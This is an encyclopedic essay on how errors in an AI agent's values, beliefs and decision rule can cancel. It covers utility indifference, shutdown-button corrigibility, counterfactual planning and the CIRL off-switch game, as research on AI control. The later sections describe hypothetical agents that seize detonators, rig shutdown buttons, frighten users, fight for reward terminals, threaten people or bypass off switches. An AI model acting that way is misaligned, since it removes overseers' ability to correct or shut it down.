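# Compensating errors between an AI's values, beliefs and decision procedure

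## Values, beliefs and decision rule: how two errors can cancel

Compensating errors in an artificial agent are flaws in two of its parts whose effects on behaviour wholly or partly cancel. For example, an agent that cares too little about doing damage may still behave carefully if it also overestimates the chance of damage. This interests AI safety researchers because designers seldom know how to specify exactly what a system should pursue, but often have some control over what it believes or how boldly it acts. If they cannot fix a flaw in one part, they may be able to offset it by adjusting another.

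People sometimes offset one of their own errors with another. Someone who is always late might set the kitchen clock ten minutes fast so that he catches his train. This works until he learns to subtract the ten minutes, or until he stops being late and the fast clock gets him to the station too early. Meanwhile, any visitor who reads the clock gets the wrong time.

### Three components

Decision theory supplies the usual way of taking an agent apart. Expected utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets it out, has three components: a utility function, which gives each outcome a number; a probability function, which gives each possible event a number between 0 and 1; and a norm for combining them. The norm is to weight the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and prefer the act with the largest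 total:

EU(act) = p(E₁)·u(x₁) + … + p(Eₙ)·u(xₙ)

Here the act leads to outcome x₁ if event E₁ occurs, and so on. In an artificial agent these become its values, its beliefs and its decision rule. The decision rule covers more than the norm, because no real machine can weigh every act and every consequence. It also includes how far ahead the agent looks and how hard it searches.

Machine learning has its own terms for some of these ideas. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, which its *reward function* assigns. Its *policy* is the action it takes in each situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) connects the two through a "planner", which is any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner therefore covers both beliefs and decision rule. The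 reward function may differ from the *designer's objective*, the standard by which people judge the agent's behaviour. For example, one agent in the game CoastRunners never finished the course because it had learned to score highly by going round in circles and crashing.

Each component can go wrong while the others are sound. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, define a separate flaw for each: an agent may choose actions somewhat worse than the best available, hold somewhat wrong values, hold somewhat wrong beliefs, or discount future rewards at the wrong rate. (Discounting is a matter of how far ahead the agent looks, so in the three-part scheme it goes with the decision rule.)

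### Repair and offset

A *repair* removes a flaw from the component that has it. An *offset* leaves the flaw in place and deliberately distorts another component to cancel the flaw's effect. The offset is *exact* if the agent then makes the same choices as an unflawed agent in every case within a stated class, and *partial* if behaviour improves on average but some choices remain wrong. Whether an offset is exact therefore depends on the class, as the example below will show.

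Two flaws can also cancel by accident, and the agent's conduct then looks the same as when the offset is deliberate. A designer who added an offset deliberately knows its purpose and can remove it once the flaw is gone. When the cancellation is accidental, nobody knows that there are two flaws, and the first person to find one will naturally want to fix it.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent maintains a server and is allowed to install a patch without asking anyone. The designer values a working patch at +10, a failed patch at −30, and leaving the server alone at 0. If the patch has probability p of working, installing it has a higher expected value than leaving the server alone when 10p > 30(1 − p), or when p is above 75%.

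Doctors face the same calculation when deciding whether to treat a patient. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) weighs the profit P from treating a patient who has the disease against the loss L from treating one who does not, and sets the threshold for treatment at L/(L + P). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes test instructions that would tell a language model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a level t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points. At a level of 75%, the penalty would be 3 points against a gain of 1, the same ratio as the server designer's 30 to 10.

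Now suppose the agent's values are wrong, and it scores a failed patch at −10. Its threshold is then 10/(10 + 10), or 50%, so it installs every patch with a 50% to 75% chance of working, which the designer would not want installed.

One offsetting error is in the agent's beliefs. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 75% is odds of 3 to 1 and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. If the agent's odds of success are all a third of their true value, it gives a patch with a true 75% chance only a 50% chance, which is the point where it begins to act. It goes ahead with a patch whose true chance is 90% (9 to 1), which it puts at 75%, and holds back on one whose true chance is 60%, which it puts at 33%. The agent therefore makes every choice as the designer would want.

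Such beliefs can be built deliberately. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to change the mix of examples in a training set so that a learner that decides at one threshold behaves as though it decided at another. Tripling the number of failures in the data, for example, moves the effective threshold from 50% to 75%. The same thing could easily happen by accident if one engineer set the penalty for failure too low and another trained the forecasts on records from a test site where patches failed unusually often. But Elkan advised leaving the data as they are and computing the decision explicitly from undistorted probabilities and the true costs. Rebalancing, he argued, has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce.

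The other offset is in the decision rule. Here the agent's beliefs are undistorted, but it installs a patch only if it expects a gain of at least 5 by its own score. Its expected gain is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, which reaches 5 at p = 75%, so the agent again behaves perfectly.

### Changing one thing at a time

The two offsets have different effects once anything else changes. The table shows the lowest probability of success at which the agent acts, first with the original stakes and then for a patch whose failure would do the designer only 10 points of harm. The agent counts harm at a third of its true size, so it scores the smaller failure at −3.33.

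| Agent | True harm 30 (right threshold 75%) | True harm 10 (right threshold 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm counted at a third, no offset | 50% | 25% |
| Harm counted at a third, odds divided by three | 75% | 50% |
| Harm counted at a third, gain of 5 required | 75% | 62.5% |
| Harm counted in full, odds still divided by three | 90% | 75% |
| Harm counted in full, gain of 5 still required | 87.5% | 75% |

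Suppose someone notices that the agent's forecasts are too pessimistic and corrects them. The agent then behaves as in the first row, acting whenever the chance of success is at least 50%. On a patch with a 60% chance of working, the designer's expected outcome is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. The agent does more damage even though it is better informed, a pattern economists know from the theory of the second best.

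Correcting the agent's values but not its odds causes a different harm by making the agent too cautious. It now requires odds of 3 to 1 but still divides the true odds by three, so it acts only when the true odds reach 9 to 1, or 90%. It therefore turns down a patch at 85% that was worth 4 points to the designer on average. Too much caution may be the more tolerable error around a server, but it is still an error.

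The odds offset still works with the smaller harm. If G is the gain from success and L is the true harm, the flawed agent compares its odds times G with L/3. Dividing the odds by three as well cancels the error for any G and L. The margin needed to cancel it, however, depends on the stakes. It is two thirds of GL/(G + L), which is 5 when the harm is 30 and 3.33 when it is 10. A fixed margin of 5 is therefore exact for the stakes the designer had in mind but too large when the harm is 10.

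The odds offset also depends on the kind of flaw in the agent's values. If the agent had scored every failure at −10, large or small, its values would have been right for the smaller harm by luck. The divided odds would then have kept its threshold at 75%, when 50% was correct.

Unlike the margin rule, the odds offset also distorts the agent's forecasts, a drawback that counting good and bad patches would not reveal. When asked for a forecast, the agent reports 50% where the true probability is 75%. It lacks *calibration*, which is the match between stated confidence and how often claims turn out true. Claims that a calibrated agent holds at 70% are true 70% of the time. A manager who uses the forecasts to plan staffing, or a second agent with sound values that relies on them, inherits the distortion without the flaw it was meant to cancel.

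### Four tests for an offset

The example yields four tests for any offset. The first is whether it still works in new situations. A *distribution shift* is a change in the kinds of situation an agent meets from those its makers trained or tuned it for. Elkan called the assumption that training and test cases come from the same population one of the most fundamental in machine learning. In the example, the stakes shifted when the harm fell from 30 to 10. A shift in the mix of cases can matter as much. An agent that meets only patches above 75% needs no offset, and its designer learns nothing about whether it has a good one. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found this problem in small language models when he used an outside rule to decide, from the model's confidence, whether it should answer. After he calibrated the confidence on one collection of trivia questions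 and moved to another, the rule did worse at the 75% level than an instruction to reply with either an answer or "I abstain".

*Component replacement* means swapping or improving one component while leaving the others unchanged. Engineers routinely do this for good reasons, but when two errors offset each other, fixing only one can make the system behave worse. The first row of the table shows this for repaired beliefs, and the last two rows show it for repaired values.

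Further learning can have the same effect without an engineer. Three in four of the patches that the agent rates at 50% succeed. An agent that tracks its forecasts will treat that gap as a mistake and correct it, and will then act on patches whose actual chance of success is as low as 50%. An agent with the margin rule has accurate beliefs, so it has no such gap to correct. But more training on the flawed reward would gradually weaken that rule too, because the rule forbids patches with a 60% chance of success, which earn an average of 2 points each under that reward.

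In *self-modification*, an agent changes its own values, beliefs, decision rule or code, or builds a successor, and it must judge the change with the components it already has. By the agent's own score, the margin rule loses those 2 points, so the agent has a reason to delete the rule. It has no such reason to change the divided odds, because under its distorted beliefs the same patch has a 33% chance and an expected value of −3.33, and turning it down looks right. In an agent that can rewrite itself, an offset in the beliefs may therefore last longer than one in the decision rule, provided that the agent never checks its forecasts. Tětek and colleagues also found that the loss from choosing imperfectly can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the time the agent has had to modify itself, whereas errors in utility, belief or discounting alone do not cause such growth. Their theorems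 do not cover flaws that a designer has set against each other.

### How real the three components are

Dividing an AI into values, beliefs and a decision rule is a modelling choice. Decision theorists dispute this division even for people. Some hold that utilities correspond to something real, such as strength of desire, while others, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, hold that they are only a convenient way to represent preferences.

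An agent's behaviour alone cannot show how to divide it into values, beliefs and a decision rule. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. They also showed that negating both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a chess player who wants to lose but always picks the move worst suited to losing makes the same moves as one who wants to win and always picks the best move. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the negated pair is about as simple as the original. Two errors can therefore cancel so completely that no record of the agent's choices would expose them. Finding them requires asking the agent for a forecast, changing one of its parts, or examining its internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model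 Agents* (2026) decodes a language model's map of a grid world from its internal activity, because an agent may miss its goal while acting sensibly on a mistaken map.

A trained network may not have separate components for values, beliefs and a decision procedure. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the policy of a sufficiently general agent encodes a model of its environment, which an observer who knows the agent's goals can extract. Such an agent can reasonably be said to have beliefs, but they are spread through its behaviour, and an engineer cannot replace them as a separate part.

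How well the description fits language models varies with their ability. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, presented the same decisions to several models as a probability threshold, as a penalty for each of the two kinds of error, and as a bet. These forms are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected utility. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds they plotted, treated them almost as equivalent, while weaker models shifted their thresholds with the wording. Moon tested models at the bottom of the range, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by telling them how likely an answer was to be right and what threshold to apply. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold strictly and 0 means ignoring it. Giving such a model a stricter threshold would therefore do almost nothing to offset a flaw in it.

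Even where the description fits, changing one component may also change another. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) raised or lowered the confidence of the model Gemma 3 27B by altering its internal activity, and the rate at which it declined to answer ranged from 7% to 66.5%. About 67% of the effect came through confidence, as intended, but 26% came through the rule that turned confidence into a choice. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a larger side effect. They gave four language models the true probability of a disease and predicted how much the models' diagnostic decisions would improve if their beliefs changed but the costs implied by their choices stayed fixed. The predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual gains, but the correlation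 rose to 0.75 when the researchers let the implied costs change too. Once given the true probabilities, the models also acted as if passing a case on to someone else cost more than before.

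## Proofs that a change in values can stand in for a change in beliefs

The server agent's two errors cancelled because expected utility multiplies each probability by a utility, and only the product affects the choice. Many pairs of beliefs and values therefore produce the same behavior. Economists studied this as a nuisance long before anyone proposed using it to make an AI safer, and their proofs show how far a change in values can stand in for a change in beliefs.

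### The equivalence

Let s stand for a state of the world, such as "the patch works", and a for an act. An agent with accurate beliefs P and the designer's utility function U gives each act the score

Σ P(s)·U(s, a), summed over all states s.

Suppose the agent has the wrong beliefs Q, and nobody can correct them. The designer can replace its utility function with U(s, a)·P(s)/Q(s). The agent then computes

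Σ Q(s)·U(s, a)·P(s)/Q(s) = Σ P(s)·U(s, a).

The agent's mistaken probabilities, Q, cancel out, so every act gets the score that a sound agent would give it. For example, an agent that thinks a flood is half as likely as it really is should give what happens in a flood about twice as much weight.

The designer has some freedom in choosing the new utilities. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's choices. Adding the same amount to every act's utility in one state doesn't either, provided that no act affects how likely that state is. The server example used multiplication. The true chance of success was 75% and the agent believed it was 50%, so the weights P/Q were 1.5 for success and 0.5 for failure. Dividing both by 1.5 counts success in full and failure at a third.

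A change in beliefs cannot always stand in for a change in values, because an agent has one probability for each state but one utility for each combination of state and act. A change in beliefs can cancel an error in values only if the error multiplies the utilities of all acts in a given state by the same positive factor. For example, no change in probabilities will correct an agent that cares too little about privacy when it copies files but the right amount when it deletes them.

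### Why choices do not reveal beliefs

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out conditions under which a person's choices seem to determine both a utility function and a single set of probabilities. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains that the probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize is worth the same in every state. Without that assumption, an observer can replace the probabilities P with almost any other probabilities Q, multiply each state's utilities by P/Q, and account for the same choices equally well.

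Baccelli illustrates this with currencies, following the statisticians and philosophers Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane. In the example, a euro will be worth one dollar if the government wins an election and two dollars if it loses. A voter who is indifferent between 10 dollars on a win and 10 dollars on a loss seems to think the two outcomes equally likely. In euros, however, she will want 20 on a win to match 10 on a loss, as though a win had a probability of only a third. The probabilities differ because the economist has changed the unit in which prizes count as constant, although the voter has not changed her mind about anything.

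Whether behaviour comes from beliefs or values matters to anyone who wants to change it rather than just predict it. In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen gives the example of people who do not wear seat belts. They need a better belt if they find belts uncomfortable, but information if they think only reckless drivers crash. Their behaviour alone may fit both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards was broader because it also let the decision rule vary. Here the decision rule is known, but observers still cannot tell beliefs from values.

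Economists have therefore looked for further evidence. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, derived both probabilities and utilities by adding hypothetical preferences to actual ones. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) uses a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose outcomes combine a state with a prize. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, kept to Savage's framework and gave an economic reason for choosing one of the many probability distributions that fit the same preferences. With an AI, engineers can gather such evidence directly, as Yamin and colleagues did with diagnoses.

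A change in values can also offset a change in beliefs in the decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey presented in *The Logic of Decision* and the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized. Jeffrey's agent assigns a probability P(X) and a desirability D(X) to every proposition X, including propositions about its own acts, rather than treating states, acts and prizes separately. It prefers the act that would be the best news. If a proposition that is certain to be true has desirability 0, then for any small enough number c, the agent's preferences stay the same when its probabilities change to P(X)·(1 + c·D(X)) and its desirabilities to D(X)/(1 + c·D(X)).

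For example, suppose a good outcome is worth +1 and a bad one −1, each with a probability of 50%. With c at 0.5, the good outcome has a probability of 75% and a desirability of 0.67, and the bad one has a probability of 25% and a desirability of −2. The agent now considers the bad outcome less likely but worse, and it acts exactly as before. This exchange is more limited than the one with states, because the change in each proposition's probability must depend on its desirability. The exchange is impossible if desirability is unbounded both above and below.

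### What the offset survives

A change in values can still cancel an error in beliefs after new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two states by how many times more likely the evidence is in one than in the other. If the agent is right about that factor, its odds and the true odds are multiplied by the same number. Suppose working patches pass a certain test 90% of the time and broken ones 30%. After a pass, true odds of 3 to 1 that a patch works become 9 to 1, and the agent's mistaken odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1. The agent's odds are still a third of the true odds, so giving failures a third of their proper weight still cancels the error.

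Learning can destroy an offset, as warned earlier, but whether it does depends on what the weights are attached to. Suppose a supplier of patches is equally likely to be careful or careless, but the agent starts with odds of 3 to 1 that it is careless. If the designer gives everything that happens under a careless supplier a third of the weight, the offset holds however many patches the agent sees. Eventually the agent knows which kind of supplier it has, and the weights stop affecting its choices because the same weight applies to everything. If the designer instead gives every failure a third of the weight, the agent's forecasts still become accurate as the record grows, but it goes on discounting failures. To survive learning, an offset must therefore correct the agent's starting beliefs about whatever it is going to learn, which requires the designer to know those beliefs.

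### What breaks it

The formula P(s)/Q(s) is undefined where Q(s) is zero. If the agent is certain that a state cannot occur, valuing the state more will not affect its choices, since any utility multiplied by zero is zero. Probabilities close to zero are nearly as troublesome. If a risk is 1% and the agent puts it at one in a million, the weight must be 10,000, and a designer who misjudges the agent's probability by a factor of ten will get the weight wrong by the same factor. Making an agent *ignore* a state it thinks possible is easier, because the designer need only make its reward there the same whatever it does. Nearly all the safety proposals below involve making an agent ignore a state.

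The offset can also fail when the agent's acts change the probabilities. Suppose a power cut does 100 points of harm and has a 10% chance of happening, but the agent thinks the chance is 20%. Giving the harm half its weight cancels the error. Now suppose the agent can pay for a generator service that lowers the chance to 5%, and that it correctly believes the chance would then be 5%. The service prevents 5 points of expected harm. The agent values it at 7.5 points, because it expects the service to cut the risk by 15 percentage points and counts the harm as 50 points. The agent needs a weight of a half if it skips the service and a weight of 1 if it pays, but a weight attached only to the power cut must be the same in both cases.

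The economists Jacques Drèze and Aldo Rustichini, whom Baccelli quotes, held that choices can separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities only where the person has some influence over which state occurs. When an agent has such influence, its choices can thus reveal whether its components are sound or contain two errors that cancel out. Baccelli disputes the "only", because choices can also reveal this when the agent follows a decision rule other than expected utility.

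Mononen uses health insurance to show that a change in values can stand in for a change in beliefs under expected utility, but not under every decision rule. A buyer who maximises expected utility may think injury likely, or think it unlikely but dread it, and buy the same policy in either case. A buyer who has no idea of the probability, and judges each policy by its worst case, will insure until being injured and being healthy are equally good. That purchase reveals how the buyer's utilities compare across the two states. Doubling the utility of one state would change the purchase, and the buyer has no single probability that could be adjusted to offset the change. Mononen calls the case of expected utility a "knife-edge". A designer who relies on substituting values for beliefs should therefore be sure that the agent maximises expected utility and does not follow a more cautious rule.

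Finally, someone may correct the agent's beliefs but leave the weights unchanged. The agent then multiplies P(s) by P(s)/Q(s), so it counts the true probability twice. This made the server agent reckless once its forecasts were corrected.

### Making an agent indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, was the first to use a change in values in place of a change in beliefs as a safety measure. He imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very capable AI would take control of the detonator before betraying anyone. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utilities so that it valued being blown up as much as succeeding. It would then have no reason to deal with the explosives first.

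The alteration does not require anyone to understand the AI's goals. It compares worlds that share a history up to some event X. For each world where X happens, it subtracts the average utility of such worlds and adds the average utility of the worlds where X does not happen. Both groups then have the same average, so the probability of X no longer matters to the AI. Armstrong advised making X something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. If the AI could work out in advance that one result was impossible, the correction would include the average utility of impossible worlds, which is zero divided by zero.

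Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, developed several indifference methods around one example. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to people it believes are 18 or over, and later serves drinks. Half the people who arrive are old enough, and appearance correctly indicates whether someone is old enough two times in three. A human checks one person in a hundred, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 point from the robot for it. The robot also loses 1 point if it asks for ID itself. Later it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

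With the wristband reward alone, the robot decides who gets a wristband by people's looks, as its designers intended. With the drinks reward alone, it serves only people with wristbands. With both rewards, it gives everyone a wristband. If it went by looks, it would be wrong about a third of the people and lose a point for one mistake in a hundred, an average loss of 1/300 per person. Half of the people would have wristbands and get a drink, so its average total would be 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300. If it gives everyone a wristband, it is wrong about half of them, and the human catches the mistake with one person in 200. The robot then loses a point and serves no drink, but it serves everyone else, so its average total is 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

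One remedy is *effective disbelief*, in which the agent behaves as if an event could never happen although it knows better. It depends on the event being *unriggable*, meaning that, from any point in the agent's history, the event has the same probability whatever the agent does next. Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 13 concerns an agent that maximises a reward R while treating an unriggable event Z as impossible. It behaves exactly like an agent with accurate beliefs that receives R if Z does not happen and a constant c if it does. The proof is short. The second agent values a policy at

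P(Z)·c + P(not Z)·(expected R if Z does not happen).

Its policy cannot affect P(Z), P(not Z) or c, so it can affect only the last term, which the first agent maximises. Someone certain that a coin will land tails would bet on tails at any odds, and so would someone who gets the same payment on heads whatever they bet.

For the robot, let Z be the event that the human does not check. The designers give the robot zero points whenever Z happens, whatever it does, so it acts as though a check were certain. If there is a check, giving a wristband to someone who looks too young has a two in three chance of losing the robot a point and a one in three chance of gaining it one from a drink, an average of −1/3. Refusing averages 0. For someone who looks old enough, giving the wristband averages +1/3 and refusing averages 0. The robot therefore goes back to deciding by how old people look. Its accurate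 belief that checks are rare is unchanged, and it could report that belief if asked.

### Changing goals without a struggle

Armstrong and O'Rourke also considered an agent that is to pursue one reward function, R, up to a certain time and another, R′, afterwards. Left alone, it would spend the first period preparing for the second. The concert robot does this when it hands out wristbands with an eye to the bar. Their solution is a *corrective reward*, a single payment at the changeover:

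C = (the most the agent could expect from then on under R) − (what it does expect under R′).

Before the changeover the agent looks forward to R′ and C together. What it expects from R′ cancels against the second part of C, which leaves the most it could have earned under R. It therefore acts as if R would last for ever, long-term plans included. Afterwards C is in the past, and the agent pursues R′ without reservation. At the concert, the correction takes away whatever the robot stood to earn at the bar from extra wristbands, so it hands them out properly and then serves whoever is wearing one. (An agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose by it, which raises the question, taken up later, of whether the correction would last.)

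Some learning algorithms don't need this correction. Q-learning rates each action as if the agent will take the best available action at the next step, so changing what the agent actually does next doesn't affect the rating. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next. It therefore needs a correction equal to the difference in rated value between the action the agent would have taken and the one it took, multiplied by the learning rate and the discount factor. Whether a flaw needs an offset can thus depend on the agent's decision rule.

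All these corrections have to match what the agent expects. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent's model of the world is accurate, and add that where it is not, designers must calculate with the agent's model, not the true one. Suppose the designers think that a wristband will bring in half a point at the bar, and deduct that much, while the robot expects a full point. The robot then still expects to gain half a point from each wristband. Giving one to someone who looks too young adds only 1/300 to the risk of a fine, so the robot would go back to giving wristbands to everyone. An offset in the values thus depends on the agent's beliefs being what the designers took them to be, and designers must recalculate it when the agent's world model improves. Armstrong had earlier suggested that the AI might do this itself, since it would be better than people at sorting possible worlds, but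 he called delegating the task potentially dangerous.

### Tying setbacks to the button

The most discussed use of indifference is the off switch. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for a utility function that would let people shut an agent down without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the shutdown. They began with one function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down, which applies once someone presses a shutdown button. They then added a correction to the second function so that the agent finds it equally attractive whether or not the button is pressed. They proved that, until it is settled whether the button is pressed, such an agent acts exactly like one that pursues its normal work and believes that nobody will press the button.

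That belief can be exploited. In their example, a coin is worth 10 points to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent assumes the button won't be pressed, and with the arm in place, that means the coin must have landed heads, so it values building the arm at 10. It treats arranging to press the button after tails as a way of preventing tails. Critics of Jeffrey's theory had long complained about this habit of choosing whatever would be the best news.

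Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky give the general form of the objection in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report that the clever repairs people suggest for the off switch tend to amount to an agent that believes the button can never be pressed. Such an agent has an incentive to "terrify the user whenever it gets a setback". A frightened user would press the button, and because the agent believes that can't happen, it concludes that the setback can't happen either.

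The belief can be less than certain. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent that treats the chance of the button being pressed as fixed at 25%. The agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and conclude that it has a 75% chance of winning.

Requiring the event to be unriggable excludes the coin example as Soares and colleagues tell it, because the arm raises the probability of a press, so Theorem 13 does not apply. But a slightly different example satisfies the requirement and still has the problem. Suppose the programmers were already going to press the button half the time, on the toss of a separate coin, and the arm makes the press depend on the agent's coin instead. The probability of a press is 50% with or without the arm, so the event is unriggable as Armstrong and O'Rourke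 define it. If the agent leaves things alone, half of the cases without a press are heads, and it expects 5. If it builds the arm, all of them are heads, and it expects 10, so it still builds the arm even though the theorem holds.

The designer needs a stronger condition, which is that the agent cannot affect how often the event happens or in which cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention a stronger property of this sort, which they call being uninfluenceable, and one of their other methods has it. In that method, the reward for a drink depends on whether the customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID. That depends on the customer's age, which the robot cannot change. The random check at the door is also safe if some outside process has settled in advance whom the human will check, and so is Armstrong's quantum measurement.

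A shutdown button can hardly ever meet the stronger, no-influence condition. People want one so that they can respond to what the agent does, and the agent can influence whatever makes them respond. Soares and Yudkowsky's objection therefore still applies to effective disbelief about human oversight, though not about lotteries and random audits. Even when the condition is met, the agent will accept any loss, however large, that occurs only if the event happens, because its reward in that case is the same whatever it does. This is harmless if nothing important is at stake when the event happens.

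Soares and colleagues found another defect, which does not depend on any coin. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey the off switch would take 1 point away from its normal work. Machinery that keeps running after a press would do 1,000 points of harm, as measured by the shutdown function. If the agent leaves the switch out, it loses those 1,000 points after a press, but the correction, which keeps the two cases equal, rises by 1,001, so the agent gains 1 point overall. It will not give up any normal work to pass the off switch on to what it builds, because the correction compensates it for the damage that the shutdown function was meant to deter.

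### Planning in a deliberately false world

Soares and colleagues thought that the problem with the coin might be solved if the agent chose its acts by what they would cause, not by what they would be evidence for. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, takes roughly that approach and puts the distortion in the agent's beliefs. His agents learn as accurate a model of the world as they can. They then construct a second model that is wrong in some chosen respect, find the best action in it, and carry out that action in the real world.

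In one design, the agent's false model contains a stop button that does nothing, so the agent expects to carry on even if someone presses it. This is a different error from believing that nobody will press the button, and it works better in the coin example. If the agent built its arm, a press on tails would still leave it with tails and no points. The arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching, and takes resources to build, so the agent has no reason to build it. In the real world the button does work, because a separate part of the system stops the agent when someone presses it.

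Another design has a terminal through which people can send the agent improved reward functions. Holtman first considers an agent that plans in an accurate model. It can earn 10 points by making paperclips, or it can type in a new reward function that gives 10 to the power of 10,000 points at every step. Typing earns nothing at first but then more than any factory could produce, so the agent would fight for the terminal even with only a 1% chance of winning. If the agent instead plans in Holtman's false model, where the initial reward function never changes, typing in a new one gains nothing, so it makes paperclips.

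Holtman had earlier built an agent of this kind by the indifference method, adding a balancing term to its reward. He reports that it behaves identically to the version with the false model, so the change in values and the change in beliefs have the same effect here. He prefers the false model because its safety properties are visible in the design, whereas the balancing term took dense proofs to analyse. The false model also avoids one drawback of the server agent's pessimism, since the accurate model remains available to anyone who wants a forecast.

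The false model can still mislead the agent in ways its designer did not choose, because the altered fact is connected to other things in the model. In Holtman's example, a paperclip maker that decides to threaten people into helping it may first block the stop button, because the modelled people, like real ones, give in to threats more readily when they cannot reach the button. It may also take the input terminal apart for scrap metal, since it is indifferent only to the terminal's signal and not to its parts. In Holtman's simulations, the modelled people sometimes attack the agent because the modelled people's terminal does not work. The real agent may then prepare for an attack that real people have no reason to make, since their terminal does work.

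### When doubt about values fails

In a different proposal, the agent starts out uncertain about what people value. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that such an agent has a reason to obey an order to shut down, because the order is evidence that carrying on would be a mistake. Here the uncertainty in the agent's beliefs makes up for the designers' inability to specify its values. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers what happens if the designers set up this uncertainty incorrectly.

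In his game, the agent can take a safe option worth 1 point or a risky one. The risky option is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the person's values that only the person knows. In one case in ten, however, a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, so the agent thinks the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Since both are more than 1, it takes the risk whatever the person advises. It therefore loses 50 points in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game, which is more than the other games can make up.

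Adding an off switch makes no difference if the agent can decide whether to obey it. The faulty agent learns about the person's values from the order to switch off, but every possibility it considers favours continuing. It is uncertain which of two values applies, but it gives zero probability to having the wrong formula, the same problem that caused the division by zero earlier, so no instruction can persuade it that the formula is wrong. This result doesn't contradict Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which assumes that the agent's beliefs about the person's values are correct.

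Checking the agent's model against human behaviour does not reliably catch such errors either. Carey considers a safeguard under which the agent first follows orders for a while and takes over only if it can predict them. If the agent cannot tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label, it will predict the person's choices perfectly and pass the test. It will then carry out the bad action every time, so if the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down.

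Hard-coding the agent to obey the off switch does help in Carey's game. The person then recommends the safe option and, if the agent takes the risky one anyway, shuts it down. This yields 1 point in nine games out of ten and 0 in the tenth, an average of 0.9. The protection disappears if the agent can find a route that avoids the point where the switch works. Carey tried adding a simple form of indifference, which gives the agent as much reward for shutting down at that point as it would expect from carrying on. If the detour yields slightly less reward than the direct route, the agent lets itself be shut down. If the detour yields slightly more, perhaps because the switch contains useful parts, the agent takes it and the losses return.

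Carey concluded that the off switch should depend on as little of the agent as possible. He proposed a small module that can override the agent's actions, with code simple enough to verify, and a slight incentive for the agent to keep the module in place. Both would have to work even when the reward function, the starting beliefs or the list of available actions is wrong. He thought such a system was feasible but did not build one.

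## Proofs about beliefs chosen to correct a decision rule

Beliefs can also make up for a flaw in the decision rule. The proofs come from a philosophical dispute about how to choose when somebody has already predicted the choice. Many philosophers defend the rule being corrected, so the dispute is partly about whether it is flawed.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent sees two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

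Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an act by what the act will cause. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the boxes, and taking both brings $1,000 more whatever they hold, so the agent takes both. Under *evidential decision theory*, the rule that Jeffrey's agent followed, an agent judges an act by what it would expect on learning that it had performed the act. The agent would expect $1 million if it learned that it had taken one box and $1,000 if it learned that it had taken both, so it takes one.

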